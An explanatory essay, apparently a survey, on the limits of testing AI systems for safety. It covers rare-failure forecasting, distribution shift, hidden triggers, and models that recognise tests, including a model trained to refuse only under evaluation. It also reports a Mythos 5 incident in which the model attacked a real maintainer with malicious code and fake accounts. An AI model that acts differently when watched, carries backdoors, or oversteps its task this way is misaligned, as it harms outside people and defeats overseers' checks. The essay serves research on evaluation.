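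To check the method, Jones and colleagues had a language model write 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They made forecasts from 100 to 1,000 of these queries and compared them with the results from sets of 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast for the riskiest query was within a factor of ten of the actual value in 72% of cases, but some forecasts were so far off that the average error was a factor of about 50. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, had an average error of a factor of about 250. It also underestimated the risk in 72% of cases, compared with 34% for the Gumbel method. Underestimates matter more than overestimates because they give developers false confidence.

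Most of these experiments measured the probability of one exact harmful sentence, which the researchers could calculate from the model's probabilities for each next word. An evaluator who sees only the answers has to repeat each query many times. With 100 repetitions, a query that produces a harmful answer once in 10,000 attempts will almost always look safe. The researchers also tried this more realistic approach on 10,000 queries, counting an answer as harmful if it contained a telltale word such as "bleach". The average error fell to a factor of about 1.5. But checking for a telltale word is a crude test, since a refusal that mentioned bleach would also count as harmful.

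The largest forecasts covered a thousand times as many queries as the test. Jones and colleagues say that deployed language models process billions of queries a day, so forecasting from 1,000 queries to one day's use means extending the line by a factor of a million or more. They expect the method to work at that scale, and point out that the extra distance is small on a logarithmic plot. But checking a forecast for a billion queries requires running about that many, and the ten points used to fit the line come from a test that may be too small to show the tail's true shape.

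The method would fail if the model had a hidden trigger. Suppose a model gives harmful answers only when a prompt contains a particular password, just as the circuits with a hidden interval fail only on certain inputs. Prompts without the password would show no rising risk, and a line fitted to them couldn't predict the risk from prompts that contain it. The method doesn't contradict the rule of three. It needs fewer tests because it assumes that risk changes smoothly from ordinary queries to the worst ones, which is plausible for some kinds of failure and false for others.

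Jones and colleagues also assume that real queries come from the same distribution as the test queries. They suggest updating the forecasts with real queries after release, which would help when users' habits drift, but less against attackers who study the model's refusals and adapt their prompts.

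## Do test results carry over to conditions that were not tested?

The rule of three assumes that test inputs come from the same mix as the inputs in use. Statisticians call a difference between the two mixes distribution shift. Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, gives the example of a self-driving car whose tests rarely include snow. Suppose it snows on one test trip in 1,000, and the car makes a dangerous mistake on one snowy trip in ten but never on other trips. The tests will show about one mistake in 10,000 trips. For an owner who meets snow on half of all trips, the rate is one in 20, which is 500 times higher, although the car is the same and the tests were accurate.

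Test results failed to carry over to new conditions long before chatbots. Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026) describe an early handwriting-recognition competition in *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*. Census workers wrote the training examples, and high-school students wrote the official test. Systems that had error rates below 1% on the Census workers' writing did substantially worse on the students' writing.

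Any number of tests without a failure sets no upper limit on the failure rate in use unless something links the mix of test inputs to the mix of inputs in use. Kaur shows that all the failures could lie in a region that the tests almost never reach and users reach almost every time. Kaur also compared two public safety benchmarks with 9,089 real questions to chatbots. By two measures of similarity, the benchmark prompts resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled the real questions. This gap is unsurprising, because the benchmarks imitate attackers and the real questions came from ordinary use, but it means that nobody can treat a failure rate on these benchmarks as the rate for ordinary users.

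### Several groups of users

Distribution shift is easiest to handle when it occurs between groups the evaluator already knows about. If m groups of users share no inputs, Wu and colleagues' lower bound implies that measuring each group's failure rate to within ε takes at least on the order of m/ε² tests. If the groups share some inputs, one test can count towards several groups.

Suppose students and nurses use the same chatbot. In both groups, 80% of prompts are everyday questions. The other 20% are homework for the students and medical questions for the nurses. The evaluator tests a blend of 8,000 everyday questions, 1,000 homework questions and 1,000 medical ones. To estimate the students' failure rate, the evaluator weights each kind of question by how common it is among students compared with the blend. Everyday questions get a weight of 1, homework questions 2 and medical questions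 0. If the chatbot fails on 80 everyday questions, 50 homework questions and 20 medical ones, the estimates are

students: (80 × 1 + 50 × 2) / 10,000 = 1.8%

nurses: (80 × 1 + 20 × 2) / 10,000 = 1.2%.

All 8,000 everyday questions count towards both estimates. The drawback is that uneven weights make an estimate noisier, because a few heavily weighted answers can swing it. The χ²-divergence (chi-squared divergence) measures how uneven the weights are. For a group's mix p and a test mix q, it is

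χ²(p‖q) = Σ q(z) × (p(z)/q(z) − 1)²,

where the sum runs over all inputs z. In words, it is the average squared distance of the weights from 1. For both students and nurses it is 0.8 × 0² + 0.1 × 1² + 0.1 × 1² = 0.2.

The χ²-radius of a set of groups is the divergence of the worst-served group, under the test mix that makes this number as small as possible:

V = min over q of max over i of χ²(pᵢ‖q).

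For students and nurses, the best blend has slightly fewer everyday questions (74%), and V is about 0.17.

Wu and colleagues prove that a constant multiple of (1 + V) × log(m/δ)/ε² tests is enough to estimate the failure rates of all m groups to within ε, with probability at least 1 − δ. Here 1 + V works like an effective number of groups. It equals 1 if all the groups send the same mix of questions, m if they share no questions, and 1.17 for the students and nurses. For 100 professions that each send 80% everyday questions and 20% questions of their own, it is about 7.8, so the evaluator needs about a thirteenth as many tests as the same method needs for 100 groups that share no questions.

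They also prove a nearly matching lower bound for test mixes where no group puts far more weight than the test mix does on inputs that the test mix almost never includes. Some growth with log m is unavoidable even when V is at most 1.

These results assume that the evaluator knows each group's mix exactly, and nobody knows this for a chatbot's users. A small error in the mix matters little when failures are common. If no set of inputs gains or loses more than one percentage point of the traffic, the failure rate can change by at most one percentage point. A failure rate of 5% would stay between 4% and 6%, but a rate of one in a million could rise to about one in a hundred.

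### A trigger that random tests rarely meet

Srivastava considers an evaluator who doesn't know what users will send and can only draw samples from the test distribution. The AI system is one of two kinds. The safe kind always behaves well, while the unsafe kind behaves differently on a set of inputs called the trigger and identically everywhere else. The letters ε and δ now have new meanings: the trigger makes up a share ε of the test inputs and a larger share δ of the inputs in use. L is how much worse the unsafe system does on the trigger, on a scale from 0 to 1, and m is the number of tests. For at least one of the two systems, the evaluator's estimate of the average harm in use will have an expected error of at least

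(δL/4)(1 − ε)^m.

If ε = 10⁻⁵, δ = 0.2, L = 1 and m = 10,000, the unsafe system fails on a fifth of the inputs in use, but only one test input in 100,000 would reveal this. The bound is 0.05 × 0.905, or about 0.045.

The reasoning is similar to that for circuits with a hidden interval of failures. There is a 90.5% chance that all 10,000 tests miss the trigger, and the evaluator must then give the same estimate for both systems. Their true failure rates are 0 and 0.2, so the two errors add up to at least 0.2 and average at least 0.1. Multiplying by 90.5% gives an expected error of at least about 0.09. Srivastava's more general argument loses a factor of two, which is why the formula gives 0.045. An evaluator who ran no tests and guessed 0.1 would be off by 0.1 for either system, so running 10,000 tests lowers the expected error by at most about 0.01.

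More tests do help, as these values of the formula show.

| Random tests | Chance that all of them miss the trigger | Lower bound on the expected error |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 90.5% | 0.045 |
| 100,000 | 36.8% | 0.018 |
| 300,000 | 5.0% | 0.0025 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.005% | 0.000002 |

The evaluator needs ln 20/ε tests, or about 300,000, to have a 95% chance of meeting the trigger at least once. This is the rule of three again, and the theorem gives a lower bound on the number of tests. No number of tests is enough only if ε is exactly zero, because (1 − ε)^m then equals 1 for every m and more tests do not reduce the bound.

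### When the evaluator chooses the inputs

An evaluator who has heard of snow won't wait for it to turn up in a random sample. Srivastava's second theorem covers evaluators who choose every input themselves and can use earlier answers to decide on the next one. The proof scatters the trigger at random over all possible inputs, so any input has a probability ε of belonging to it, whatever the evaluator's reason for trying it. The expected error in the worst case is then at least

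(εL/4)(1 − mε).

With the same ε and m, this is 0.9 × 10⁻⁵/4, or about two in a million.

The number is so small because the scattering makes the trigger as rare for users as for evaluators. Each input a user sends has a probability of only ε of belonging to the trigger, so on average the unsafe system fails on one input in 100,000 in use, not one in five. An evaluator who reported a failure rate of zero without running any tests would be off by one in 100,000 on average. The theorem is correct, but it does little to establish whether testing can reveal a serious danger.

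Srivastava acknowledges this, and says the larger gap arises only if the deployment side has "privileged information". Whoever supplies the inputs during deployment would have to know where the trigger lies, for example by holding a secret key that the evaluator lacks. A third theorem covers that case, but it depends on unproven cryptographic assumptions and on the evaluator having limited computing power.

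The paper's abstract makes the much broader claim that "no black-box evaluator can reliably estimate deployment risk for such models" if the expected number of tests that meet the trigger stays bounded. Only the theorem about random sampling fully supports this claim without extra assumptions. The abstract mentions the need for privileged information a few lines later, but quoting the claim alone would make the result sound far stronger than it is.

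The random-sampling bound applies to the car in the snow, since snow is rare in the tests and common for some owners, but a tester can take the car somewhere snowy. The bound is a serious obstacle only if nobody thinks of the trigger or if somebody has hidden it. Srivastava warns that the proofs use worst-case systems and don't imply that ordinary trained models have such triggers. A system that recognises tests could have one, however. Srivastava shows that a good enough probe of a model's internals, combined with samples of real use, would avoid the bound.

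### What unlabelled inputs cannot settle

Machine-learning researchers have studied a similar problem in training, which they call domain adaptation. A learner gets inputs with correct answers from a source, such as one person's email, and has to do well on a target, such as another person's email, from which it gets inputs without answers. Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, examined three assumptions about how the source and target are related:

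- **Covariate shift:** the correct answer to any given input is the same in both, and only the frequency of inputs changes.
- **Similar inputs:** the rules that the learner is choosing among can barely tell source inputs from target inputs.
- **A shared solution:** at least one of those rules does well on both.

Earlier work had shown that similar inputs and a shared solution are together enough for successful learning. Ben-David and colleagues proved that the covariate shift assumption, which much of the field relied on, cannot replace either condition.

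In one of their examples, the source consists of odd numbers, all labelled 0, and the target consists of even numbers without labels. The learner has to pick a cut-off, with one label below it and the other above. Odd and even numbers alternate along the line, so no cut-off separates them and the inputs count as similar. No number has two different labels, so covariate shift holds as well. But the even numbers might all be labelled 0 or all be labelled 1, and the learner sees the same data in both cases. Whatever rule it picks, its error rates in the two cases add up to 100%, so at least one of them is 50% or more. More odd numbers don't help. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, likewise states that when the source and target don't overlap, making their inputs look alike cannot supply the missing labels.

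These theorems are about training a system, but an evaluator wants to know how well a trained system will perform. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (2022) similarly proves that, without assumptions about the kind of shift, nobody can estimate a classifier's accuracy on a target distribution from unlabelled inputs.

A made-up example shows the difficulty. A spam filter marks a message as spam if it contains a link. In the office where the evaluator tests the filter, half of all messages contain a link. Spam makes up 90% of the messages with a link and 30% of those without one, so the filter is right 80% of the time. In a second office, 75% of messages contain a link, and nobody has labelled any of the messages there.

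If messages with and without links are each as likely to be spam as before, the filter will be right 85% of the time in the second office. But it will be right only 75% of the time if spam and ordinary mail each contain links as often as in the first office and there is just more spam. In the first office, 75% of spam contained a link, compared with 12.5% of ordinary mail, so 75% of the second office's messages could contain links only if every message were spam. The unlabelled messages fit both explanations equally well, however many the evaluator collects. A handful of labelled messages would show which is right, because messages without a link are mostly ordinary mail in the first case and all spam in the second.

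Stronger assumptions can make adaptation possible, but it can still require many examples. Ben-David and Urner show in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation* that even under very strong assumptions, the number of examples needed grows without limit as the number of possible inputs grows, although most of the examples can be unlabelled.

All these results assume that the learner or evaluator has no correct answers from the target. This assumption often fails for chatbots, because a developer with records of what users ask can run a new model on those prompts and judge its answers before releasing it.

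### Sampling from real use

OpenAI has tried to forecast a new model's misbehaviour before release. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took conversations that users had held with an earlier model, removed identifying details, and cut each one off after a user's message. The new model wrote the next reply, and an automatic grader checked it for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. After the release, the researchers ran the same grader on real traffic to check their forecasts. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases in total.

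The simulation's forecasts were much better than those from a set of deliberately difficult prompts. Where the real rate of a misbehaviour had changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change 92% of the time, compared with 54% for the difficult prompts. But for GPT-5.4, the simulation's forecasts were no better overall than assuming that no rate would change, partly because many of the rates barely did.

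The worst forecast concerned "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. The researchers predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 for GPT-5.4, but the real figure was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues separated the sources of error and found that the largest errors came from differences between the simulated and real environments, such as how the model's tools behaved, rather than from distribution shift. With a perfect copy of the environment, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. This is encouraging because engineers can improve a simulation, but the evidence comes from successive versions of one product. Williams and colleagues warn that the method may not work after a sudden change in what a model can do, because old conversations contain no requests that depend on the new ability.

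Rare failures are also hard to find by sampling from real use, because a simulation of a million conversations will probably miss a failure that occurs once in 10 million.

Outside evaluators have no access to OpenAI's records, so the researchers tried substituting WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. Forecasts based on WildChat were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for those based on recent private data.

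### Staged release and monitoring

Another way to test under real conditions is to release a system to a few users first. If a service with a billion uses a day sends 1% of them to a new model, a failure that happens once in a million uses will happen about ten times on the first day. Before release, the developer would have needed 3 million well-chosen tests to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

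Staged release works best if the developer picks the first users at random, because volunteers and early adopters may ask for different things. In *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, Seegmiller and Preum (2026) grouped WildChat's users by when they first appeared and how often they sent prompts. They compared small language models trained on one group's conversations with models trained on another's, using the second group's prompts. The models trained on the first group lost 88% of these comparisons on average. This suggests that good results with the first users may not carry over to later ones, but it is only indirect evidence about staged release, because the experiment concerned training and the groups differed in more than their starting date.

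Even a representative sample goes out of date. Thomas and colleagues kept 19 open models fixed and tested them on 12 collections of material with known dates, such as scientific papers and patents. Predicting each year's score from the previous year's alone gave an average error about a third smaller than predicting it from the average of all earlier years. On a benchmark of programming problems, again with unchanged models, the error in predicting the next month's score more than doubled when the latest available result was a year old instead of a month old.

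A developer can respond by monitoring the system throughout its use and repeating the measurements on recent traffic. This doesn't contradict the impossibility results, because it supplies judged answers from the conditions of use, which those results assume the developer lacks. The resulting certificate covers last month's mix of inputs, and any claim about next month still assumes that the mix won't change much. Monitoring also finds a failure only after it has happened to someone. Developers may accept that for a wrong answer about a recipe, but not for a failure that could kill many people.

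### Conditions too dangerous to stage

Some of the conditions that matter most for safety are ones that evaluators must not create or release a system into as an experiment, and hope never to observe. For example, nobody damages a nuclear reactor's core to find out how its control software responds.

Williams and colleagues ran into a milder version of this problem when they simulated coding agents, models that carry out long tasks by running commands and editing files. An agent's behaviour depends on the state of outside systems, which is often too complicated to reconstruct. But letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause "the very harms we are trying to forecast", such as leaked data or damaging changes.

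To address this, the researchers had a second language model imitate the outside systems. They gave it the original conversation, a copy of the code as it stood at the time, examples of past responses from the same tools, and read-only access to some network services. Another model then had to say which of two continuations was real. It picked the simulated one 49.5% of the time, close to chance, compared with 11.6% when the simulator had none of this help. This is good evidence that the simulation looks realistic for ordinary work at OpenAI, where the researchers had about 120,000 real examples to draw on, but there are no such examples of a catastrophe.

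Testing a system in a real disaster would be unethical whatever the budget, although no theorem forbids it and a single run might be very informative. This ethical limit has the same effect on certification as a theorem-like limit, because it keeps ε, the share of dangerous conditions in the tests, at zero. Srivastava's first bound then stays at δL/4 however many other tests the evaluator runs.

Evaluators can pay for a better simulation, but the certificate then depends on the claim that the system would behave the same way in the real event. A direct check of that claim would compare the simulation with the event. Evaluators can partly check it by comparing the simulation with milder incidents and past accidents. They can also test the steps of a dangerous sequence separately, as Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues do, but they cannot run the most dangerous sequences in full to check the result.

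## Can tests certify a system that recognises when it is being tested?

A simulated disaster can be accurate in every way its designers thought of and still mislead them, because the AI system may detect that it is a simulation. Unlike a car's brakes, which work the same way whether or not anyone is testing them, a language model can pick up signs of a test, such as a company that doesn't exist, and behave differently. This ability is called evaluation awareness, and it doesn't require a plan to deceive anyone. It includes cases where a model has merely learned to refuse requests worded like test questions and complies when people word them differently.

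### Santos-Grueiro's theorem

Santos-Grueiro treats alignment, meaning whether a system reliably acts as intended, as a hidden property that evaluators try to infer from behaviour. The theorem uses these terms:

- θ is a hypothesis about the system's alignment, and Θ is the set of all hypotheses under consideration.
- h is a history, meaning everything that the evaluator and the system have exchanged so far. H_E is the finite set of histories that the tests cover.
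- z is anything the system can observe that tends to go with being tested, such as a standard opening instruction.
- π_θ(a | h, z) is the probability that the system takes action a after history h and signal z, if θ is true.

The theorem assumes that the evaluator sees only histories in H_E, that Θ includes systems whose behaviour can depend on z, and that at least two hypotheses, θ and θ′, predict the same behaviour on H_E but different behaviour elsewhere. Under these assumptions, no test confined to H_E can show whether θ or θ′ is true.

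The proof takes a few lines. Suppose the evaluator sends messages o₁, o₂ and so on, and the system responds with actions a₁, a₂ and so on. For a given signal z, the probability of the whole record is

P(o₁) × π_θ(a₁ | o₁, z) × P(o₂ | h₁) × π_θ(a₂ | h₁, o₂, z) × …

where h₁ is the history after the first exchange. The evaluator's messages depend only on the history, so the P factors are the same under θ and θ′. The π factors are the same by assumption, since every history lies in H_E. The two products are therefore equal for every signal, and so are their averages over the signals that the tests give off. Every possible record is as likely under θ as under θ′, so any rule for judging records passes both equally often.

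Santos-Grueiro illustrates this with a program that crosses a grid containing a bridge and deadly lava. In the tests, guardrails always line the bridge, but in use they are present only half the time. One version avoids the lava regardless, while another takes a risky short cut when it detects few guardrails. Over 100,000 test runs each, the careful version failed 0.009% of the time and the other 0.008%. In use, the careful version failed 0.024% of the time and the other 48.4%.

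### What the proof needs and what awareness adds

The proof depends almost entirely on the assumption that θ and θ′ agree on everything tested and differ elsewhere. It remains valid if z is deleted from every line. The theorem therefore holds even for systems that cannot recognise tests, and in that form it is the familiar argument that some other system would give the same answers on the tested inputs and wrong ones elsewhere. Grete Hermann objected that von Neumann had assumed what he set out to prove. A reader could raise a similar objection here, although Santos-Grueiro states the assumption openly and presents the result as conditional.

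Evaluation awareness gives a reason to think that such a pair of hypotheses exists, and explains why more testing might not separate them. Normally, each new test leaves fewer ways for θ and θ′ to differ, and if a chatbot accepts only a million prompts, testing all of them leaves none. But if every test begins with an instruction that real users never send, a chatbot that behaves well only after that instruction will pass on all million prompts. In Srivastava's terms, ε, the share of tests that could reveal the fault, is then exactly zero, so the limit on tests of this kind is theorem-like.

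If the system recognises tests imperfectly, the result gives only a lower bound on the number of tests needed. Suppose one test in 20 looks like real use to the system, and it misbehaves in one in 100 of those. On average, one test in 2,000 then reveals the problem, so about 6,000 tests have a 95% chance of revealing it. A system that misbehaves only when it is almost certain it is not being tested could require far more.

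Santos-Grueiro also proves a bound that helps the evaluator. Let I be the information, in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits), that the system's observations carry about whether it is in a test. The probability of any given behaviour can then differ between tests and use by at most √(2I). If I is zero, each behaviour is equally likely in both.

By the same reasoning, if the best possible detector, using everything the system can observe, is right only 51% of the time when sorting equal numbers of tests and real conversations, the system's failure rate can differ between the two by at most two percentage points. This limit is useful for common failures but very weak for rare ones, because a failure rate of one in a million during tests could still be 2% in use.

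Tests narrow the set of possible hypotheses about a system, and Santos-Grueiro does not conclude that they are useless or that a system that passes them is probably deceptive. If a chatbot refuses 1,000 dangerous requests that plainly come from an evaluator, this counts strongly against the hypothesis that it readily complies with such requests even when observed. Santos-Grueiro calls the remaining hypotheses an indistinguishability class, and more tests of the same recognisable kind cannot distinguish between them. The practical lesson is to look for a different kind of evidence, such as the system's internal activity. This is good advice, although it depends more on the facts about evaluation awareness than on the proof.

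### A model built to switch

Santos-Grueiro built the Chameleon to show that a real language model can belong to such a class. It is a version of Llama-3.2-3B, a small model with openly available weights, trained further on about 1,500 examples. It was trained to output a label meaning "refuse" when the opening instruction stated that it was under evaluation, and a label meaning "comply" when the instruction indicated normal use. On new prompts with the original instructions, it output the right label every time.

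The experiment shows that a language model can contain such a switch and that ordinary training methods can easily install one. Santos-Grueiro takes this as evidence against the hope that training would exclude conditional behaviour because it favours simple solutions. But the training rewarded the switch directly, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether a model would develop one if nobody were trying to install it.

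The Chameleon also depended heavily on exact wording. Santos-Grueiro rephrased the opening instructions and ran 2,880 cases, half meant to signal evaluation and half normal use. The model chose the right label in 15.9% of them, down from 100%. It chose the wrong label in 501 cases, each time refusing where it should have complied. In the remaining two thirds it produced neither label, though Santos-Grueiro treats the 84-point fall as a difference in which policy the model follows. The Chameleon had learned to react to particular sentences, so it is not evidence that models can recognise an unfamiliar test.

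### Can models tell tests from real use?

Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, credit Joe Needham and colleagues with the first systematic measurement of how well models recognise tests. In 2025, Needham's team collected 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources, some from tests and some from real use, and asked nine leading models to tell them apart. They scored the models by AUROC, the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen transcript from real use. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect sorting gives 1. The best score was 0.83 overall and 0.95 on agentic transcripts, where a model uses tools to carry out a task.

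Li and colleagues updated the method with 413 transcripts from tests and 333 from real use. After each transcript, they asked the model up to five questions, such as whether the interaction was meant for a real task or for assessment. They chose the questions separately for each model, because questions that work well on one model can do little better than chance on another. The 12 models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, with Claude Opus 4.6 scoring highest. The newest model from each of the three large developers scored higher than that developer's older ones. Model size may also matter, since Anthropic's lowest scorer, Claude Haiku 4.5, is also its smallest model in the comparison.

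Models that seem to recognise tests may partly be responding to unrelated features of a conversation. Li and colleagues had six models judge real coding conversations involving different models. All six rated the ones with Claude Opus 4.5 as most like real use. The identity of the model in the conversation accounted for about 11% of the variation in scores, when ideally it would account for none. The judges also mistook real use for a test about half the time. If a system behaved well whenever it suspected a test, such mistakes would make it behave well in much of its real use too.

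These scores measure what a model can do when asked. Li and colleagues treat them as an upper limit on what it would notice unprompted, but this assumes the model answers honestly, which nobody has checked. A model that recognised tests and hid it would get a low score.

### Recognising a test and acting on it

Developers also look for remarks such as "this is probably a test" in a model's written reasoning. According to Li and colleagues, Apollo Research found such reasoning in up to a third of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's runs in tests for scheming. Anthropic reported that the share for Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 20% to 80% during its training.

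In October 2025, Anthropic withheld the full results of one set of tests for Claude Haiku 4.5 because of the model's remarks about being tested. The tests were many variants of three scenarios, involving blackmail, attempted murder and framing someone for financial crimes. In the system card, the document it publishes with each model, Anthropic said it did "not trust it to be representative" of behaviour in real extreme situations (quoted in Willison, 2025). According to the system card for Claude Sonnet 5, that model did better than Sonnet 4.6 on most measures of alignment but also made significantly more remarks about being tested. Either better training or greater awareness of being tested could improve the results, so the scores alone don't show how much each contributed.

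A model's remark that it is being tested is neither necessary nor sufficient for a change in its behaviour. A model may recognise a test without mentioning it. Models that don't write out their reasoning mention tests less than 1% of the time, but this doesn't show that they are unaware of them. A model may also write that it is being tested and then behave exactly as it would have anyway.

### The attack on a real maintainer

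An incident in July 2026 shows how hard it is to separate these possibilities. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing the hacking skills of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, which had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network and had access to the real internet. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) describes the most severe case, in which the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. No real-world harm resulted. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions that affected real people and organisations in nine of the 43 runs.

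During a test, Mythos 5 attacked people outside the test and, in its reasoning, called them "personas", wrongly treating them as part of it. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, therefore distinguish two kinds of awareness. A model that thinks its surroundings are simulated may behave worse than it would in real use, because nothing seems to be at stake, and this can make it look more dangerous than it is. If it thinks someone is testing its alignment, it may behave better, which can make it look safer than it is.

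To find out whether the belief caused the attack, the researchers replayed the incident in a simulation. Long tasks overflow a model's working memory, so the model periodically continues from a summary of its earlier work. The researchers stopped just before the attack and added up to 16 pieces of information to the summary, suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered, when asked directly, that an attack would harm a real person and was out of bounds. But it still attacked in every sample, even after all 16 additions. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it attacked in three of 25 samples.

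Changing what the model said about the situation therefore did not change what it did. Its claim that the maintainer was simulated may have been a by-product of its drive to finish the task rather than the reason for the attack. The model's arguments support this reading. For example, it inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, although human programmers use such assistants too. Järviniemi and colleagues identified 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument, and every one they observed favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. They call this "motivated reasoning", but acknowledge that their evidence for its cause is indirect. They also could not rule out that the model noticed the replay was itself a simulation.

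They also tested eight models on 100 invented, simulated hacking challenges and recorded how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the challenge.

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason given for holding back |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
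| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

Two models scored zero for different reasons. GPT-5.5 mostly held back because it saw practical obstacles, so its zero is little evidence of what it would do if the attack were easier. Opus 5.5 mostly objected to the attack itself, which looks like better alignment. However, the newer Anthropic models also suspected an alignment test much more often than Mythos 5. Mythos 5 raised that possibility in only 2% of its runs, although it identified the test's purpose in 45% when the researchers asked afterwards.

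Järviniemi and colleagues therefore say they cannot confidently attribute the newer models' lower attack rates to better alignment. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether training or awareness of being tested explains the lower rates. Attack rates cannot settle the question, because either could produce low rates in a test that the model recognises.

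GPT-6 Astra's result may instead overstate how often it would attack targets it believed were real, because in 89% of its runs it stated that the results its tools returned were fabricated. Its attacks were still outside the limits of the task. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model says it is in a simulation, partly because some models also say this in real use. Mythos 5, for example, mistook a real person for a simulated one.

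### Making tests harder to recognise

Evaluators can try to remove the signs of a test, so that the assumption that z carries information no longer holds. Santos-Grueiro's bound implies that a system cannot behave differently in tests and in use if nothing it observes distinguishes them. Existing benchmarks are far from meeting that condition. When Li and colleagues showed three leading models a range of standard benchmarks, the models answered "test" to more than 83% of the questions about them on average.

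More realistic tests have had mixed results. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* describes a more elaborate simulation, in which Souly, Kirk and colleagues tested whether four leading models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants in an AI laboratory. They found no confirmed sabotage. This is reassuring to the extent that the models thought the laboratory was real, since a model that recognised the test could also have refrained from sabotage.

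The hacking challenges show how thoroughly a model can inspect its surroundings. In one run, Mythos 5 examined the security certificate of what appeared to be GitHub, a website where programmers share code. It reasoned that no simulation could have a genuine certificate, so the site must be real. But the site was simulated, and the simulator had also invented the output of the tool that displayed the certificate. In another run, the same model decided that the whole site was fake. An evaluator who controls everything a model sees can forge any sign of real use, but the forgery works only if the model can't find an inconsistency. GPT-6 Astra usually recognised the forgery, so Järviniemi and colleagues left that model out of their replay of the incident.

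Realism can also be dangerous. Connecting a test to the real internet means testers don't have to fake anything, but it also let Mythos 5 reach a real maintainer. Even with that connection, the model treated real people as simulated. AISI no longer allows internet access by default in its hacking tests.

In principle, a developer could also undermine the same assumption by making real use look more like a test. This might restrain a system that behaves well when observed, but a system that takes risks in situations it classifies as unreal could take more of them.

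### Tests built from real conversations

Another way to remove signs of testing is to build tests from real use, as OpenAI does when it has a new model continue users' old conversations. Marcus Williams, Cameron Raymond and Micah Carroll proposed this in 2025, partly to get around evaluation awareness. It challenges both the assumption that tested histories differ from those in use and the assumption that the system can tell them apart.

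Some traces remain, however, because another model wrote the earlier replies in the conversation, and the new model might notice. Li and colleagues looked for such traces by having models rewrite up to the last nine messages of a conversation. Conversations that began with a Claude model still looked more like real use than those that began with a GPT or Gemini model, and which model came first still accounted for 8% to 11% of the variation in the scores. They recommend using conversations from the same family of models. The traces might matter less when a developer tests a new version on its predecessor's conversations. However, these experiments only cover what models say about a transcript, not how they behave.

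OpenAI's own forecasts are more direct evidence, because its researchers compared them with behaviour after release. The largest errors came from flaws in the simulated environment, which suggests that evaluation awareness did not greatly distort the rates the researchers measured. Evaluators can infer much less from this comparison about a system that would misbehave only when it could do serious damage, because few ordinary conversations offer that opportunity.

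### Suppressing the recognition itself

An evaluator with white-box access can change the model's reaction to the test rather than the test itself. The evaluator first looks for a pattern of internal activity that accompanies recognising a test. According to Li and colleagues, Jord Nguyen and others found such a pattern in Llama-3.3-70B in 2025, and another group found that the signal grows predictably with model size in four families of open models. The evaluator then suppresses the pattern, or pushes the activity in the opposite direction, while the model takes the test. If this works, the model behaves as it would without the signal z, and the evaluator sees behaviour that the theorem assumes cannot be observed.

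Changing a model's internal representation of being tested is also the most direct experiment on whether awareness affects behaviour, because the test itself stays the same. Li and colleagues cite several studies, including work by Anthropic, in which such changes altered safety-relevant behaviour. In those models, at least, the representation influenced behaviour whether or not the models mentioned being tested.

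If misbehaviour becomes more common when the evaluator suppresses the pattern the model uses to recognise a test, the original score was probably too favourable, unless the change damaged something else in the model. If misbehaviour does not become more common, the model may behave equally well in real use, or it may still be recognising the test through a pattern that the researchers missed. A certificate based on this method therefore needs evidence that the suppression was complete, and good behaviour during the test cannot provide that evidence.

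## Do undecidability and computational hardness limit the testing of real AI systems?

A system's code, weights and inputs determine everything it will do, so an evaluator who has the complete code and weights doesn't need to guess from its answers how it will treat untested inputs. But working out that behavior from the code can be impossible. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can predict, for every program, whether that program will eventually halt or run forever. Several researchers have used this result to argue that nobody can verify that an AI system is safe.

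Turing's proof starts from the assumption that a program D can correctly report, for any program and any input, whether the program halts on that input. Someone could then write a program G that takes any program n and uses D to check whether n halts when given its own code as input. G loops forever if D reports that n halts, and halts if D reports that n doesn't. When G runs on its own code, it loops forever if D reports that it halts, and halts if D reports that it loops forever. D is wrong either way, so D cannot exist.

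The halting problem is therefore undecidable, meaning that no single algorithm can correctly determine, for every program, whether it halts. An evaluator can still confirm that a program halts by running it until it stops. But no procedure can confirm that a program never halts in every case where that is true. If one could, the evaluator could decide the halting problem by running that procedure alongside the program and waiting for one of them to finish.

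### Solve a puzzle, then open the safe
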